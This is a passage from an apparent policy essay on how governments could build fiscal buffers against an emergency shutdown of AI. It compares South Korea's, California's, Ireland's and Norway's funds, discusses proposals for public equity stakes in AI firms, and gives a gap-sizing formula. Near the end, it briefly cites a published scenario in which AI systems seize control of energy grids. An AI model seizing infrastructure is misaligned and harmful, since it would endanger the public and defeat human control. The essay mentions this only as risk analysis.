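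But counting the assets as well as the debt also shows a weakness in the government's case. In the September plan, government debt was due to rise by 106 trillion won in 2027, about as much as the fund would hold in reserve, so South Korea's net assets would grow by almost nothing in a year of record revenue.

The South Korean government expected its official budget deficit, which leaves out the social security funds, to fall from 3.9 percent of GDP in 2026 to 0.1 percent in 2027, as 김 (2026) reports in *총지출 820.9조원, 12.8% ↑…미래대응기금 162조원 신설*. The forecast includes 158.5 trillion won of windfall revenue, equal to almost a fifth of planned spending. Chile's method would subtract most of that windfall and show a large structural deficit. That result depends on the estimate of trend revenue being right, and the government's finances would be much stronger if the rise in revenue proved permanent.

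The September budget raised spending by 12.8 percent, compared with 2.8 percent in 2024 and 2.5 percent in 2025, when revenue was weak. The government says that it also cut 38.6 trillion won from existing programs and that debt will fall from 51.6 to 48.3 percent of GDP. But raising spending this much in a boom is procyclical, whether or not there is a stabilization fund.

### Can project money also be a reserve?

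President Lee Jae Myung told the Assembly in November that the fund would be both a platform for investment and "a mechanism to keep public finances stable as tax revenue fluctuates more widely" (quoted in Yi, 2026, *Lee pitches future-oriented fund as he seeks parliamentary support for record-high budget*). Once the government spends 39 trillion won on projects, that money will not be available in an emergency. The buffer is the 129.2 trillion won reserve rather than the 201.5 trillion won reported in headlines.

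Spending on the projects also leaves less in the reserve for a crisis. The Assembly Budget Office expects windfall revenue, meaning revenue above the trend, in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030. The fund could still receive investment returns and any excess revenue. If it received nothing, projects costing 39 trillion won a year would use up the present reserve in a little over three years, even without a crisis.

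Ending the projects would avoid this, but many are hard to end. The Budget Office classified 21.2 trillion won of the proposed project spending, nearly 47 percent, as likely to recur every year. Some of that spending has since moved to the ordinary budget, which will still have to fund it. When windfall revenue stops, ministers will have to choose between closing programs that young people rely on and spending the reserve on them.

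Much of the spending is also not new. Parliamentary staff found that 53 of the fund's 129 proposed projects, with 40 percent of the money, had moved from elsewhere in the budget. Another 17 percent was for reorganized programs and 43 percent was for new ones. When the fund pays for an existing program, it frees money in the ordinary budget, so a temporary windfall can support permanent spending that never appears in the fund's accounts.

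Some projects fit the fund's purpose poorly. The growth account included 350 billion won for electricity discounts that the state power company had previously financed. The proposal also contained 100 billion won for special allowances and incentives for staff at public institutions, and a small amount for ministers' official residences. These sums are minor in a fund of this size, but they show how easily ordinary spending can end up in it.

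The Assembly also used the reserve before the fund had opened, drawing on it instead of issuing bonds to pay for 4.1 trillion won in net additions to the 2027 budget. The additions include childcare fees, daycare meals and allowances for veterans, which the state will have to pay again the following year. The two parties had argued for months about whether to save the windfall or repay debt, and then agreed to spend some of it. This is the kind of pressure that Tornell and Lane describe, although 4.1 trillion won is only about 3 percent of the reserve.

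The case for combining investment and saving is partly political, because voters might not tolerate a government that saved the entire windfall while many young people struggled to find work or housing. A fund may survive longer if it gives voters something now. The government also argues that the country could lose its position in the AI industry if it waits to invest. If the projects raise growth, they will bring in taxes later.

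AI investment is still a poor substitute for a reserve, because a slump in AI would reduce both tax revenue from the chip industry and the value of the investments. In an emergency withdrawal of AI, the state also could not sell half-built data centers to pay pensions. The September budget assigned 21.3 trillion won to AI and to three large projects in semiconductors, physical AI such as robotics, and data centers. Some of that money comes from outside the fund, but all of it makes the country more dependent on the industry that produced the windfall.

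The IMF welcomed the fund as a buffer and warned against using volatile revenue for permanent spending. Kim Hak-soo of the Korea Development Institute, a government think tank, proposed that the government estimate how much cash it needs, compare the cost of holding that cash with the benefit of repaying debt, and put the rules for deposits and withdrawals into law. A legal minimum for the reserve would best protect it from the project accounts, because ministers could then expand the projects only with money above that minimum.

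### California's automatic deposits

In California, AI affects the budget mostly through the personal income tax, which supplies well over half of the state's general revenue. California taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3 percent. A small number of very rich residents pay a large share of the income tax, so revenue depends heavily on the stock market.

Suppose an employer promises an engineer 1,000 shares when they are worth $100 each, and the price has risen to $200 by the time she receives them. The state taxes the full $200,000 as pay that year, twice the amount it would have taxed if the price had stayed at $100. If she later sells the shares at $250, the state also taxes the further $50,000 as a capital gain. An investor who already owns the shares and does not sell them owes nothing on the increase.

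California can therefore collect a lot of revenue from AI companies that have not made a profit, as long as investors think they will. That revenue can fall quickly in a crash, because employees' shares are worth less when they receive them and investors have fewer gains to report.

Proposition 2, which voters approved in 2014, added a savings rule for this kind of revenue to California's constitution. Each year the state must set aside 1.5 percent of its general revenue. It must also set aside any capital gains taxes above 8 percent of general tax revenue, less the share that another constitutional rule reserves for schools. Until 2029–30, half the money goes to the state's rainy day fund and half to paying down debts.

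Suppose the state collects $200 billion in general taxes, of which $24 billion comes from capital gains. The first part of the rule requires $3 billion. Capital gains taxes exceed the 8 percent threshold by $8 billion, and if schools are entitled to 40 percent of that, $4.8 billion remains. The state therefore sets aside $7.8 billion, and half of this, $3.9 billion, goes into the rainy day fund. Officials revise the deposit in later years, once they know how much capital gains tax residents owed.

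The rule makes the state save more in a stock market boom without anyone having to decide that there is one. But it singles out only capital gains. The engineer's $200,000 of shares counts as wages, so the tax on it does not add to the capital gains part of the deposit, even though it depends on the same share price. The state will therefore save much less in a boom that raises revenue mainly through stock-based pay than in one where investors sell their shares.

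The required deposits also stop when the fund reaches 10 percent of general tax revenue, or $20 billion in the example. Any further money goes to infrastructure. A state with such volatile revenue could lose more than the fund's maximum in a single bad year.

### Spending the reserve while revenue rises

To use the rainy day fund or reduce a deposit into it, the governor must declare a budget emergency and the legislature must then agree by a majority vote. An emergency can be a natural disaster or a year in which the state cannot afford to match the highest of its last three budgets, adjusted for population and prices. The state can therefore qualify even when revenue has not fallen, if spending has grown faster than revenue for long enough. It can normally withdraw no more than half the fund in the first year.

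California made its first large withdrawal from its stabilization fund in 2020, taking out $7.8 billion, about half the fund, because officials expected the pandemic to cut revenue sharply. Share prices then soared, and the state ran a huge surplus and refilled the fund. The forecast was badly wrong, but the withdrawal was reasonable because officials could not have known how soon the market would recover.

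The withdrawals that began in 2024 are harder to defend. Tax revenue had fallen sharply after the stock market dropped in 2022, and the state had taken on new commitments during the boom. Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature agreed to withdraw about $5 billion from the state's reserve in 2024–25 and $7 billion in 2025–26. By the second year, enthusiasm for AI was raising income tax receipts, but the state still used the reserve because spending exceeded revenue.

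In November 2025, California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, forecast a shortfall of almost $18 billion for 2026–27. Revenue was higher than the state had assumed in June, but the state constitution required nearly all of the gain to go to schools, reserves and debt, and other programs had become more expensive. The office expected the gap to grow to about $35 billion a year from 2027–28. It also warned that excitement about AI might have overheated the stock market, in which case much of the new revenue was temporary.

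Newsom's budget proposal of January 2026 was far more optimistic. Its revenue forecast for three fiscal years was about $42 billion higher than the previous budget's, which reduced the projected shortfall for the coming year to about $3 billion. The administration acknowledged that a fall in the stock market could make the shortfall much larger, but did not include one in its forecast. Both sides had the same tax receipts to work from and disagreed mainly about how long they would last.

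Governor Newsom has a reasonable case for the withdrawals. California must balance its budget each year, so without the reserve it would have had to cut services more deeply or raise taxes. Spreading the withdrawals over two years also kept part of the fund for a worse emergency. Newsom has also proposed raising the limit on the fund from 10 to 20 percent of general tax revenue. In 2024 the state created an account to hold part of a projected surplus until the revenue arrives, which should prevent it from spending money it might not receive.

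A reserve can cover a temporary gap, but the Legislative Analyst was describing a permanent one. California's experience qualifies the evidence that constitutional rules work better than ordinary laws, because the constitution made the state save in good years but did not stop it from committing to spend more than its normal revenue. If AI shares crash, California will enter the slump with a partly used fund and a budget that was already in deficit during the boom.

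### Ireland's two savings funds

Ireland has an unusually large corporation tax windfall for a country its size. Its corporation tax revenue rose from less than 5 billion euros in 2014 to about 28 billion in 2024, excluding a one-off payment of back taxes that the European Union's highest court ruled Apple owed. Three corporate groups paid 46 percent of that 28 billion, according to an Irish Fiscal Advisory Council estimate that 김 cites in comparing Ireland's funds with South Korea's. Two of the three are technology companies. The tax authority does not name the groups, but they are widely believed to be Apple, Microsoft and the drugmaker Eli Lilly.

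Ireland's corporate tax revenue is only partly tied to AI. It began to surge around 2015, before the current boom, when multinationals moved patents and other intellectual property to Ireland. Apple earns most of its money from phones and other devices, and Eli Lilly has profited from drugs for diabetes and obesity. Microsoft sells AI services, but also office software and ordinary cloud computing. An end to the AI boom would probably reduce Irish revenue less than a change in American tax law that led these companies to report their profits elsewhere.

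Ireland is still a useful comparison, because its windfall also depends on decisions by a few foreign firms. In 2024 it created two funds and gave them different jobs:

- The Future Ireland Fund is a savings fund for costs such as pensions and health care as the population ages. The state is supposed to deposit 0.8 percent of GDP each year from 2024 to 2035 and cannot withdraw anything before 2041. It can reduce the deposits if its finances deteriorate badly.
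- The Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund is closer to a stabilization fund. The state plans to add 2 billion euros a year until 2030, and can use the money to keep up public investment in a downturn. Between 2026 and 2030 it can also spend a limited part on designated environmental projects.

Each fund's investments match its purpose. The long-term fund can hold a large share of its money in stocks because it has until 2041 to recover from a crash. The other fund holds mostly cash and safe bonds that the state can sell quickly. South Korea's single fund has to serve both purposes, and its managers cannot know which one they will have to pay for first.

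However, Ireland's deposits hardly respond to the windfall. If corporation tax rose by 10 billion euros because companies reported 70 billion more in profits in Ireland, and GDP rose by the same 70 billion, the required deposit would increase by only 0.56 billion, and the government would be free to spend the other 9.44 billion. Under South Korea's formula, most of an increase above the trend would go to the fund at first. One advantage of a fixed deposit is that ministers cannot reduce it by redefining the windfall.

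By one estimate, Ireland will save only about one euro in eight of the corporation tax it collects from 2026 to 2030. The state does not need to save all of it, since some of the tax comes from lasting business activity. If half the revenue were temporary, Ireland would be saving a quarter of the temporary part. The other three quarters would pay for higher spending or lower taxes that Ireland might not be able to afford later.

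The government replies that it is running a surplus and that the country badly needs housing, water systems and a stronger electricity grid. Multinationals have complained about shortages of all three, so spending on them might protect the tax base better than saving the money in a foreign fund. Van der Ploeg and Venables make a similar argument for countries that are short of capital. The argument is a much weaker defense of higher day-to-day spending, which has also grown quickly, because the state has to pay a larger payroll every year, whereas a new water main costs much less once it is built.

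### How the three compare

| | South Korea | California | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state saves | Expected tax revenue above a ten-year trend, but part of it goes to projects | 1.5% of general revenue and some capital gains tax; half pays down debts until 2029–30 | 0.8% of GDP, plus 2 billion euros a year until 2030 |
| Who sets the deposit | Ministry forecasts the windfall; parliament approves the fund's plan | Formula in the constitution | Amounts in ordinary law |
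| Who can release money | Government, within a plan that parliament approves | Governor and legislature, after declaring an emergency | Government, within legal limits; nothing from the long-term fund before 2041 |
| Permitted uses | Projects, revenue shortfalls and redeeming bonds | Any public service during an emergency | Future costs; investment in a downturn; some environmental projects |

South Korea's formula captures the most revenue when a boom begins, but its government also has the most freedom to spend that revenue. Ireland protects its long-term savings best, at least on paper, but leaves most of the windfall outside the funds. California's constitution makes saving automatic, but the state used much of its reserve while the AI boom was still under way. None of the three has yet cut spending to a level it could afford without the windfall.

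The differences would matter in an emergency withdrawal of AI. South Korea could use its reserve as soon as revenue fell below the benchmark. California would easily meet the conditions for a budget emergency, but might be able to use only half of its fund in the first year. Ireland could draw on the smaller of its funds, but couldn't use the larger one until 2041 unless parliament changed the law. Rules that stop politicians from spending savings in ordinary times also keep the money out of reach in an emergency, so a government that wanted to prepare for an AI shutdown would have to name one in advance as a reason to open the fund.

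All three buffers collect cash from taxes, whereas American proposals would give shares in AI companies to the public. The buffers can therefore hold assets that have little to do with AI, although South Korea's September bill also allowed its fund to buy stocks.

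## Whether a fund would hold its value if AI were withdrawn

A stabilization fund is useful only if its assets keep their value when the state's revenue falls. Suppose a government collects 100 a year in taxes on AI companies and has saved 300. If AI is withdrawn and the savings are in short-term government bonds, the fund can replace the lost revenue for three years. If the savings are in AI shares that fall by 80 percent, the fund has 60 left, which lasts about seven months.

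This is partly why oil states invest abroad. Most of the companies in Norway's fund do not earn more when oil is expensive. In the second half of 2014, when oil lost about half its value, a fund with Norway's current holdings would have gained 5.7 percent. That estimate comes from *Stress testing*, a yearly report by Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of Norway's central bank that runs the fund.

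The same holdings offer much less protection against trouble in AI. Seven American technology companies that have invested heavily in AI, including Nvidia and Microsoft, account for roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In 2022 they accounted for just over a fifth, according to the British magazine Prospect. A government that invests across the world's stock markets now puts a lot of its money into companies like these, even if it doesn't intend to bet on AI.

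### The stress test of Norway's fund

Every year the fund's managers estimate how much it would lose in several imagined crises. The table shows their estimates for the fund's holdings at the end of 2025, with the previous year's version of the AI scenario for comparison.

| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | −53% | +10% | −35% |
| Fragmented world (trade barriers and rival blocs) | −49% | −5% | −37% |
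| Regional debt crisis | −39% | −15% | −32% |
| Extreme weather and food shortages | −24% | −10% | −20% |
| AI correction, previous year's version | −29% | +9% | −18% |

The fund keeps about 70 percent of its money in shares, so the AI correction costs it about NOK 7.4 trillion, or 12 years of withdrawals at the level proposed for 2027. The gain on bonds offsets only 7 percent of the loss on shares.

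In the managers' scenario, companies' enormous spending on AI fails to make the economy more productive, so investors expect slower growth in profits and demand a higher return for the risk of owning shares. The losses spread beyond AI because people who own shares feel poorer and companies find it harder to raise money. Central banks then cut short-term interest rates, which makes existing bonds more valuable because they still pay the older, higher rates.

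The managers then turned the story into changes in dividend growth, the extra return investors demand for owning shares, expected inflation, real interest rates, and the extra return on long-term bonds. They based the size of each change on past crises, statistical models and other evidence, and estimated how strongly each type of asset would react.

A textbook formula, simpler than the managers' method, shows how small changes in these quantities can halve share prices:

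*share price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − dividend growth)*

A share that will pay a dividend of 3 next year is worth 3 ÷ (0.07 − 0.04), or 100, if investors require a 7 percent return and expect dividends to grow by 4 percent a year. If they come to require a 9 percent return and expect growth of 3 percent, it is worth 3 ÷ (0.09 − 0.03), or 50, even though next year's dividend has not changed.

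Norges Bank Investment Management considers all these scenarios unlikely. The AI correction is harsher than a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, which would cost the present fund about 30 percent. The managers made it much harsher than the AI scenario in the previous edition of their *Stress testing*, where the fund lost 18 percent, because AI investment had grown and the stock market had become more concentrated. The estimated loss on shares nearly doubled in a year, to 53 percent, so it is better read as a judgment about how bad a crash could plausibly be than as a measurement.

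The main effect on Norway's budget would come through the 3 percent spending guideline. If the fund fell by 35 percent, a withdrawal equal to 2.7 percent of its value before the fall would equal about 4.2 percent afterward. To get back to 3 percent, the government would have to cut withdrawals by 28 percent, or about NOK 170 billion a year at the level proposed for 2027. That cut is larger than the one that would follow ten years without real returns.

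Even if Norway's reduced fund earned nothing, however, it could cover the proposed withdrawal for about 24 years. A similar loss would be more serious for a government with a small buffer, because it would reduce three years of cover to about two.

### If governments switch AI off

In the stress test, AI disappoints investors but keeps running. The earlier edition listed regulation as a possible cause, but only because it might keep AI investments from making a profit. Neither edition includes an order to switch the systems off, so the effects of such an order have to be inferred.

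AI developers would almost certainly lose more in a shutdown than in an ordinary crash, after which they could still sell their products, perhaps at lower prices. After a shutdown, a company that sells only AI would have no revenue, and its shares might be worth only what investors would pay for the chance that the ban ends. Chipmakers could sell some chips for other uses, but far fewer than before.

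Other companies would probably also do worse in a shutdown than in a crash caused by disappointment with AI, because a bank or a retailer would lose tools it already uses, not just productivity gains it had hoped for. A few firms would benefit, such as those that sell human services in competition with AI. The damage would also be larger the more useful AI had become, because a shutdown would end profits that AI was really producing, whereas a crash after false hopes ends only the expectation of profits.

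The effect on bonds is harder to predict. In the AI correction, bonds gain because central banks cut interest rates. A shutdown would make many goods and services harder to produce, which could raise prices and make central banks reluctant to cut rates. The extreme weather scenario also involves inflation, caused by food shortages, and bonds lose 10 percent. Governments would also have to borrow heavily in a shutdown. As an illustration, if shares and real estate fell as in the AI correction but bonds fell by 10 percent, Norway's fund would lose about 40 percent instead of 35 percent. Nobody knows how far shares would fall.

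Losses could also be smaller. Investors might treat a short suspension as temporary, and if the danger had been visible for months, they might have sold their AI shares before the order came. But if the shutdown became permanent, neither would help a government much, because it would eventually suffer the full loss.

### Which taxes would survive

How much a government would need from its fund depends on which taxes would still raise revenue. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out which taxes a government should rely on as AI advances.

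They begin with taxes on labor, which are the main source of revenue today. As AI does more of the work, a smaller share of the economy's income goes to wages. In their model, the most a government can raise from labor taxes is

*maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))*

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital and ε measures how much less people work when the government taxes their wages more. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives a third of income, the maximum is 50 percent of output. If capital's share rises to 90 percent, the maximum falls to less than 10 percent. No government would want to tax labor at these limits, but the fall shows how little labor taxes could contribute.

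Korinek and Lockwood propose that governments then rely mainly on consumption taxes, which people pay whether their money comes from wages, dividends or savings. They calculate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace all its current taxes. In a later stage, AI systems own or control most capital and use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption. Even consumption taxes then miss much of the economy, so the government has to tax AI capital directly.

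They compare this last tax to harvesting from a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 percent. A society that cares more about the future would tax less and let the capital grow.

Their model does not include a shutdown, but it implies that a government following this path would become more exposed to one at each stage. Revenue from labor taxes might even recover after a shutdown, as companies hired people to do the work again, provided the state had kept its system for collecting those taxes. Revenue from consumption taxes would probably fall less than AI profits, because people still have to buy food and can spend their savings, but it would drop sharply if most households were living on income from AI. A tax on AI capital would raise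 almost nothing once the systems were off.

Korinek and Lockwood also favor heavier taxes on rents, including the rent from unimproved land. A tax on land rent would suit a government worried about a shutdown, because the land would remain if AI were withdrawn, although it might lose value in a recession.

One argument for public ownership of AI shares is that they would act as insurance. If AI replaces most workers, labor taxes shrink but AI shares should become very valuable. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but people still have jobs and pay taxes. The argument is sound for those two outcomes, but not for a shutdown late in the transition. By then the government would already have lost much of its labor tax revenue, and it would lose the value of its shares as well.

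### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed 50 percent tax on AI stock would create the largest fund of this type. His bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act of June 2026, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales. The bill covers AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate its AI business from them.

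Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly payout of 5 percent would give everyone in the country more than $1,000. The government could also use the money for health care, education and housing.

Supporters argue that the public should share AI companies' profits because the companies built their products from the public's accumulated knowledge and creative work. They also want the public to have a say, through a seven-member commission that would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate its members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants the commission to block harmful decisions and says the public must be able to slow AI down. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of public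 stakes overlook their civic benefits. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey that found 69 percent support for the idea.

The voting shares are the best answer to the worry that a public fund would protect the industry. With half the votes, the commission could block most decisions that need a shareholder majority, and it might learn of a danger earlier than a regulator would. But legal power does not remove the financial reason to hesitate. The Dutch government had the power to cut gas production at Groningen, but its budget influenced how quickly it did so.

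At the sponsors' valuation, the fund would hold about $20,000 in AI shares for every American. If the government ordered a shutdown, a family of four would lose more than $4,000 a year in payments, and the $80,000 in shares held for them would lose most of its value. Alaskans came to see a similar payment as something they were entitled to. A shutdown might still be popular if the danger were obvious, but governments may have to act on uncertain evidence, and the payments would give every household a reason to want more proof.

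The fund would also be a poor source of cash. It could not sell its shares, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders expects the payouts to come from company dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI firms are not yet profitable. A 5 percent payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion. The fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends. Large technology companies pay out far less than 5 percent of their value today, and after a shutdown most AI companies would pay no dividends at all. Congress could lift the ban on sales, but by then hardly anyone would want the shares.

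Sanders' office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the federal government, will bear the losses. The government would not have paid for the shares, but if it had begun to pay for health care or housing with the dividends, it would have to find that money elsewhere or cut the programs.

### The Trump administration's smaller stake

The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. President Donald Trump has supported a smaller version of the idea. In June 2026 he told reporters that a public stake in AI companies would almost be a "partnership with the American public", as quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that each leading AI company give up a 5 percent stake. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI floated this idea days after the US government had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, and that Google, Meta and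 Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part.

At the beginning of July the talks were still very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government also had no formal fund to hold the shares. In February 2025 Trump had ordered officials to plan one within 90 days, according to the White House's *Trump Orders Plan for a United States Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2025), but Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute pointed out that an executive order cannot create such a fund. The government has instead bought stakes in individual companies, including 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel.

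A 5 percent stake would give the government a weaker motive to protect the industry than a 50 percent one. At the valuation Sanders uses, the smaller stake would be worth at most $700 billion and pay about $100 per person a year. But it would also give the government less control, and critics suspect that companies would be buying leniency. Fortune observed that OpenAI could gain considerable political goodwill at little cost by donating a small stake before selling shares to the public. When the talks became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, and Axios noted that owning part of the company would give the government an interest in that decision.

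Free-market critics make the same objection. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Financial Express that a government with a stake would concentrate on making its investment pay off. DeHaven doubts that a government can be a neutral regulator of a company it partly owns. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that government stakes could lead to nationalization.

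These critics are right about the incentive, but refusing the shares would not remove it. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent, so the government already has a claim on about a fifth of a profitable AI company's taxable income. Shares would add to the government's financial interest and make it more visible, especially if households received the dividends directly.

A charitable fund would avoid part of the problem because the state would not have built its budget around the money. The people and projects the fund supported would still suffer in a shutdown. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) describes the Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic announced in October 2026, which would start with 5 percent of the company's shares if stockholders approve.

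### What a buffer could hold instead

The previous year's stress test gives separate results for many types of asset. Its AI scenario is the milder one, so the differences between asset types are more useful than the size of the losses.

| Asset | AI correction | Debt crisis | Fragmented world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds, under 3 years | +1% | 0% | 0% |
| Government bonds, 3 years or more | +12% | −25% | −5% |
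| Corporate bonds | +10% | −17% | −6% |
| Unlisted infrastructure | +2% | −11% | −2% |
| Shares in emerging markets | −15% | −38% | −41% |
| Shares in large companies, rich countries | −31% | −49% | −47% |
| Shares in small companies, rich countries | −35% | −55% | −54% |

Long-term government bonds gain the most when AI disappoints, but they fall by a quarter if investors lose confidence in governments' finances. A shutdown might combine these two scenarios, since it would damage the economy and force governments to borrow. Short-term bonds hold their value in all three scenarios because they soon repay the full amount, so they are the safest choice for money that a government might need immediately.

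Short-term bonds, however, earn little. Suppose they earn 1 percent a year after inflation, while a diversified fund earns 4 percent, about what Norway's has averaged, until a crash cuts its value by 35 percent. If the crash comes after five years, 100 invested in the diversified fund is worth 79, compared with 105 in bonds. If it comes after 20 years, the diversified fund is worth 142 and the bonds 122. The two are equal after about 15 years. A government that fears an AI shutdown in the next decade should therefore keep its savings for that shutdown in short-term bonds, even if it invests its pension savings in shares. Ireland keeps two funds for roughly this reason.

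A government could also buy shares in companies that have little to do with AI, but this would give a fund limited protection. Small companies lose slightly more than large ones in the AI correction, even though the leading AI companies are all large, because a crash makes investors wary of shares in general. Emerging-market shares do better, but they include TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Infrastructure such as wind farms keeps its value well in the test, but may take months to sell. Avoiding AI companies would matter more in a shutdown than in an ordinary crash, and it would at least keep a fund from adding to the risk. South Korea's fund adds to it by using chip taxes to pay for AI projects.

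A government could in theory buy options that pay out when AI shares fall, but few investors would want to sell them to the one party that could order the shutdown. A government that profited from its own order would also face accusations of giving it for the money.

The remaining choice is to save by repaying public debt. Repaid debt cannot lose value in a crash, and no foreign government can freeze it the way Western governments froze Russia's reserves. But the state then has no cash in an emergency unless it can borrow again. Chile could borrow in 2020 because lenders trusted it. If AI were withdrawn worldwide, many governments would want to borrow at once, and lenders might be most cautious about the countries that had relied most on AI. This supports the South Korean government's decision to hold some cash while in debt.

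Short-term foreign bonds would also have an advantage specific to South Korea. If chip exports collapsed, the won would probably fall, and each dollar in the reserve would then pay for more pensions and salaries at home. The United States has no equivalent, because the safe asset that other countries buy is its own debt. It also runs a large deficit, so it would have to borrow the money for a cash reserve. To build a buffer of any size, it would first have to borrow less in the years when AI revenue is high.

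## How large a buffer would have to be, and whether it would change the decision

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what an emergency withdrawal of AI would cost a government. Britain may have come closest. In June 2026 a directive from President Trump forced the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Fable 5 model. Anthropic could not cleanly separate them from American users, so it withdrew the model worldwide until the US government lifted the restriction. The British Cabinet Office then ordered an urgent study of what losing such models would cost the country, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. Officials expected to finish within weeks, but their findings do not seem to be public. The calculations here are therefore illustrations based on assumptions, not forecasts.

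### The yearly gap

Suppose a government's budget is balanced before the withdrawal. Three amounts then determine how much money it is short of each year:

- *s* is the AI-derived revenue that stops, as a share of the budget.
- *k* is the share of all other revenue that the state loses because the economy shrinks.
- *e* is extra spending on the unemployed and on replacing AI in public services, as a share of the budget.

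*yearly gap = s + k(1 − s) + e*

The term *k* applies only to 1 − *s* because *s*, the AI revenue, is already counted as lost. If *s* is 10 percent, *k* is 5 percent and *e* is 3 percent, the gap is 10 + 4.5 + 3, or 17.5 percent of the budget. A government that spends 1,000 a year would be short by 175.

To cover that gap for three years, the government would need savings worth 52.5 percent of one year's budget. To cover the gap forever from investment returns of 3 percent, it would need savings worth nearly six years' budgets (17.5 ÷ 0.03 = 583 percent).

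The smaller fund could still be enough for a permanent loss if the government raised taxes and cut spending gradually. If the government closed a fifth of the original gap each year, the fund would pay out 17.5 percent of a year's budget in the first year, then 14, 10.5, 7 and 3.5 percent, which also adds up to 52.5 percent. So a fund of about half a year's budget could cover the gap for three years without any adjustment, or for five years while the government adjusted fully. The adjustment would still be painful because the state would be permanently poorer.

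The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Case | *s* | *k* | *e* | Yearly gap | Fund for three years | Fund for a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little reliance on AI | 3% | 3% | 1% | 7% | 0.2 budgets | 2.3 budgets |
| Main example | 10% | 5% | 3% | 17.5% | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Deep recession | 10% | 10% | 5% | 24% | 0.7 | 8.0 |
| Heavy reliance on AI | 30% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 1.3 | 14.0 |

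### What is known about the inputs

The best available basis for estimating *k* is an IMF staff paper on Britain. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if foreign AI became more expensive. In its model, companies adopt AI for a task when it saves more than it costs, and AI raises British output by 3.26 percent within five years and by about 8 percent within ten. A 25 percent markup on foreign AI reduces the five-year gain to 0.54 percent, which costs the country about £82 billion a year. A 40 percent markup eliminates the near-term productivity gain.

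A withdrawal would presumably also wipe out the gain. If other tax revenue fell in line with output, *k* would be about 3 percent after five years of using AI and 7 percent after ten, so 5 percent is a reasonable middle value. But the economic model describes companies that never adopt AI because it is too expensive. A company that has to give up AI overnight may already have dismissed the people who did the work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that businesses that had built the AI model into their operations stopped mid-task during the June withdrawal. The first year could therefore be much worse than the economic model implies. Economists also disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity over a decade, with estimates cited by Bellon and colleagues ranging from below 1 percent to 35 percent.

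The official figures for *s* cover only a fall in share prices. In March 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official budget forecaster, considered a 15 percent fall in British shares. Newsquawk's *UK OBR Forecasts* reports that this would raise government borrowing by £15 billion the following year, which is roughly 1 percent of public spending. If the cost rose in proportion, the 53 percent fall in shares in the Norwegian stress test would cost Britain about £53 billion, or almost 4 percent of spending. South Korea could lose much more, because its windfall revenue equals about 19 percent of its 2027 budget. Some of that revenue would remain, since phones and ordinary computers also need memory chips. A value of 10 percent for *s* lies between the figures for the two countries.

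The value of *e* is the least certain. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026), a Vanderbilt University paper on how Congress should prepare for a slump in AI investment, notes that nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs after the 2008 financial crisis. If the federal government paid that many people $20,000 each per year, it would spend $180 billion a year, or about 2.5 percent of its budget. That would leave little of the example's 3 percent for replacing AI in hospitals and tax offices.

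Unemployment might also rise less than it did after 2008. Companies that lost their AI systems would need people to do the work, so they would hire some workers while data center builders and software firms laid others off. It is unclear whether the hiring or the layoffs would be larger, and rehiring would take time.

The formula leaves out some potentially large costs. Ramzanali describes how insurers, pension funds and private lenders have helped finance data centers, so losses on that debt could spread far beyond the technology industry. He opposes bailing out AI firms, but some companies have already raised the possibility of government support. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, floated a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure in November 2025, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Companies would have a better argument for compensation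 if the government ordered the shutdown than if investors lost confidence in them.

Another published estimate, from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), puts the damage from blackouts at $2.26 trillion in a scenario where AI systems seize control of energy grids and countries pull AI out of critical infrastructure. That figure is the value of the electricity that customers in the United States and the European Union would go without if 5 to 15 percent of demand went unmet for three months. It could be mistaken for the cost of a withdrawal, but it measures part of the harm that an earlier withdrawal might prevent.

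### How far existing funds would go

The Korea Herald puts South Korea's Future Fund at 201.5 trillion won, about 24 percent of the 2027 budget. In the main example, that would last 1.4 years. If the fund lost 35 percent of its value, as Norway's would in an AI crash, it would last 0.9 years.

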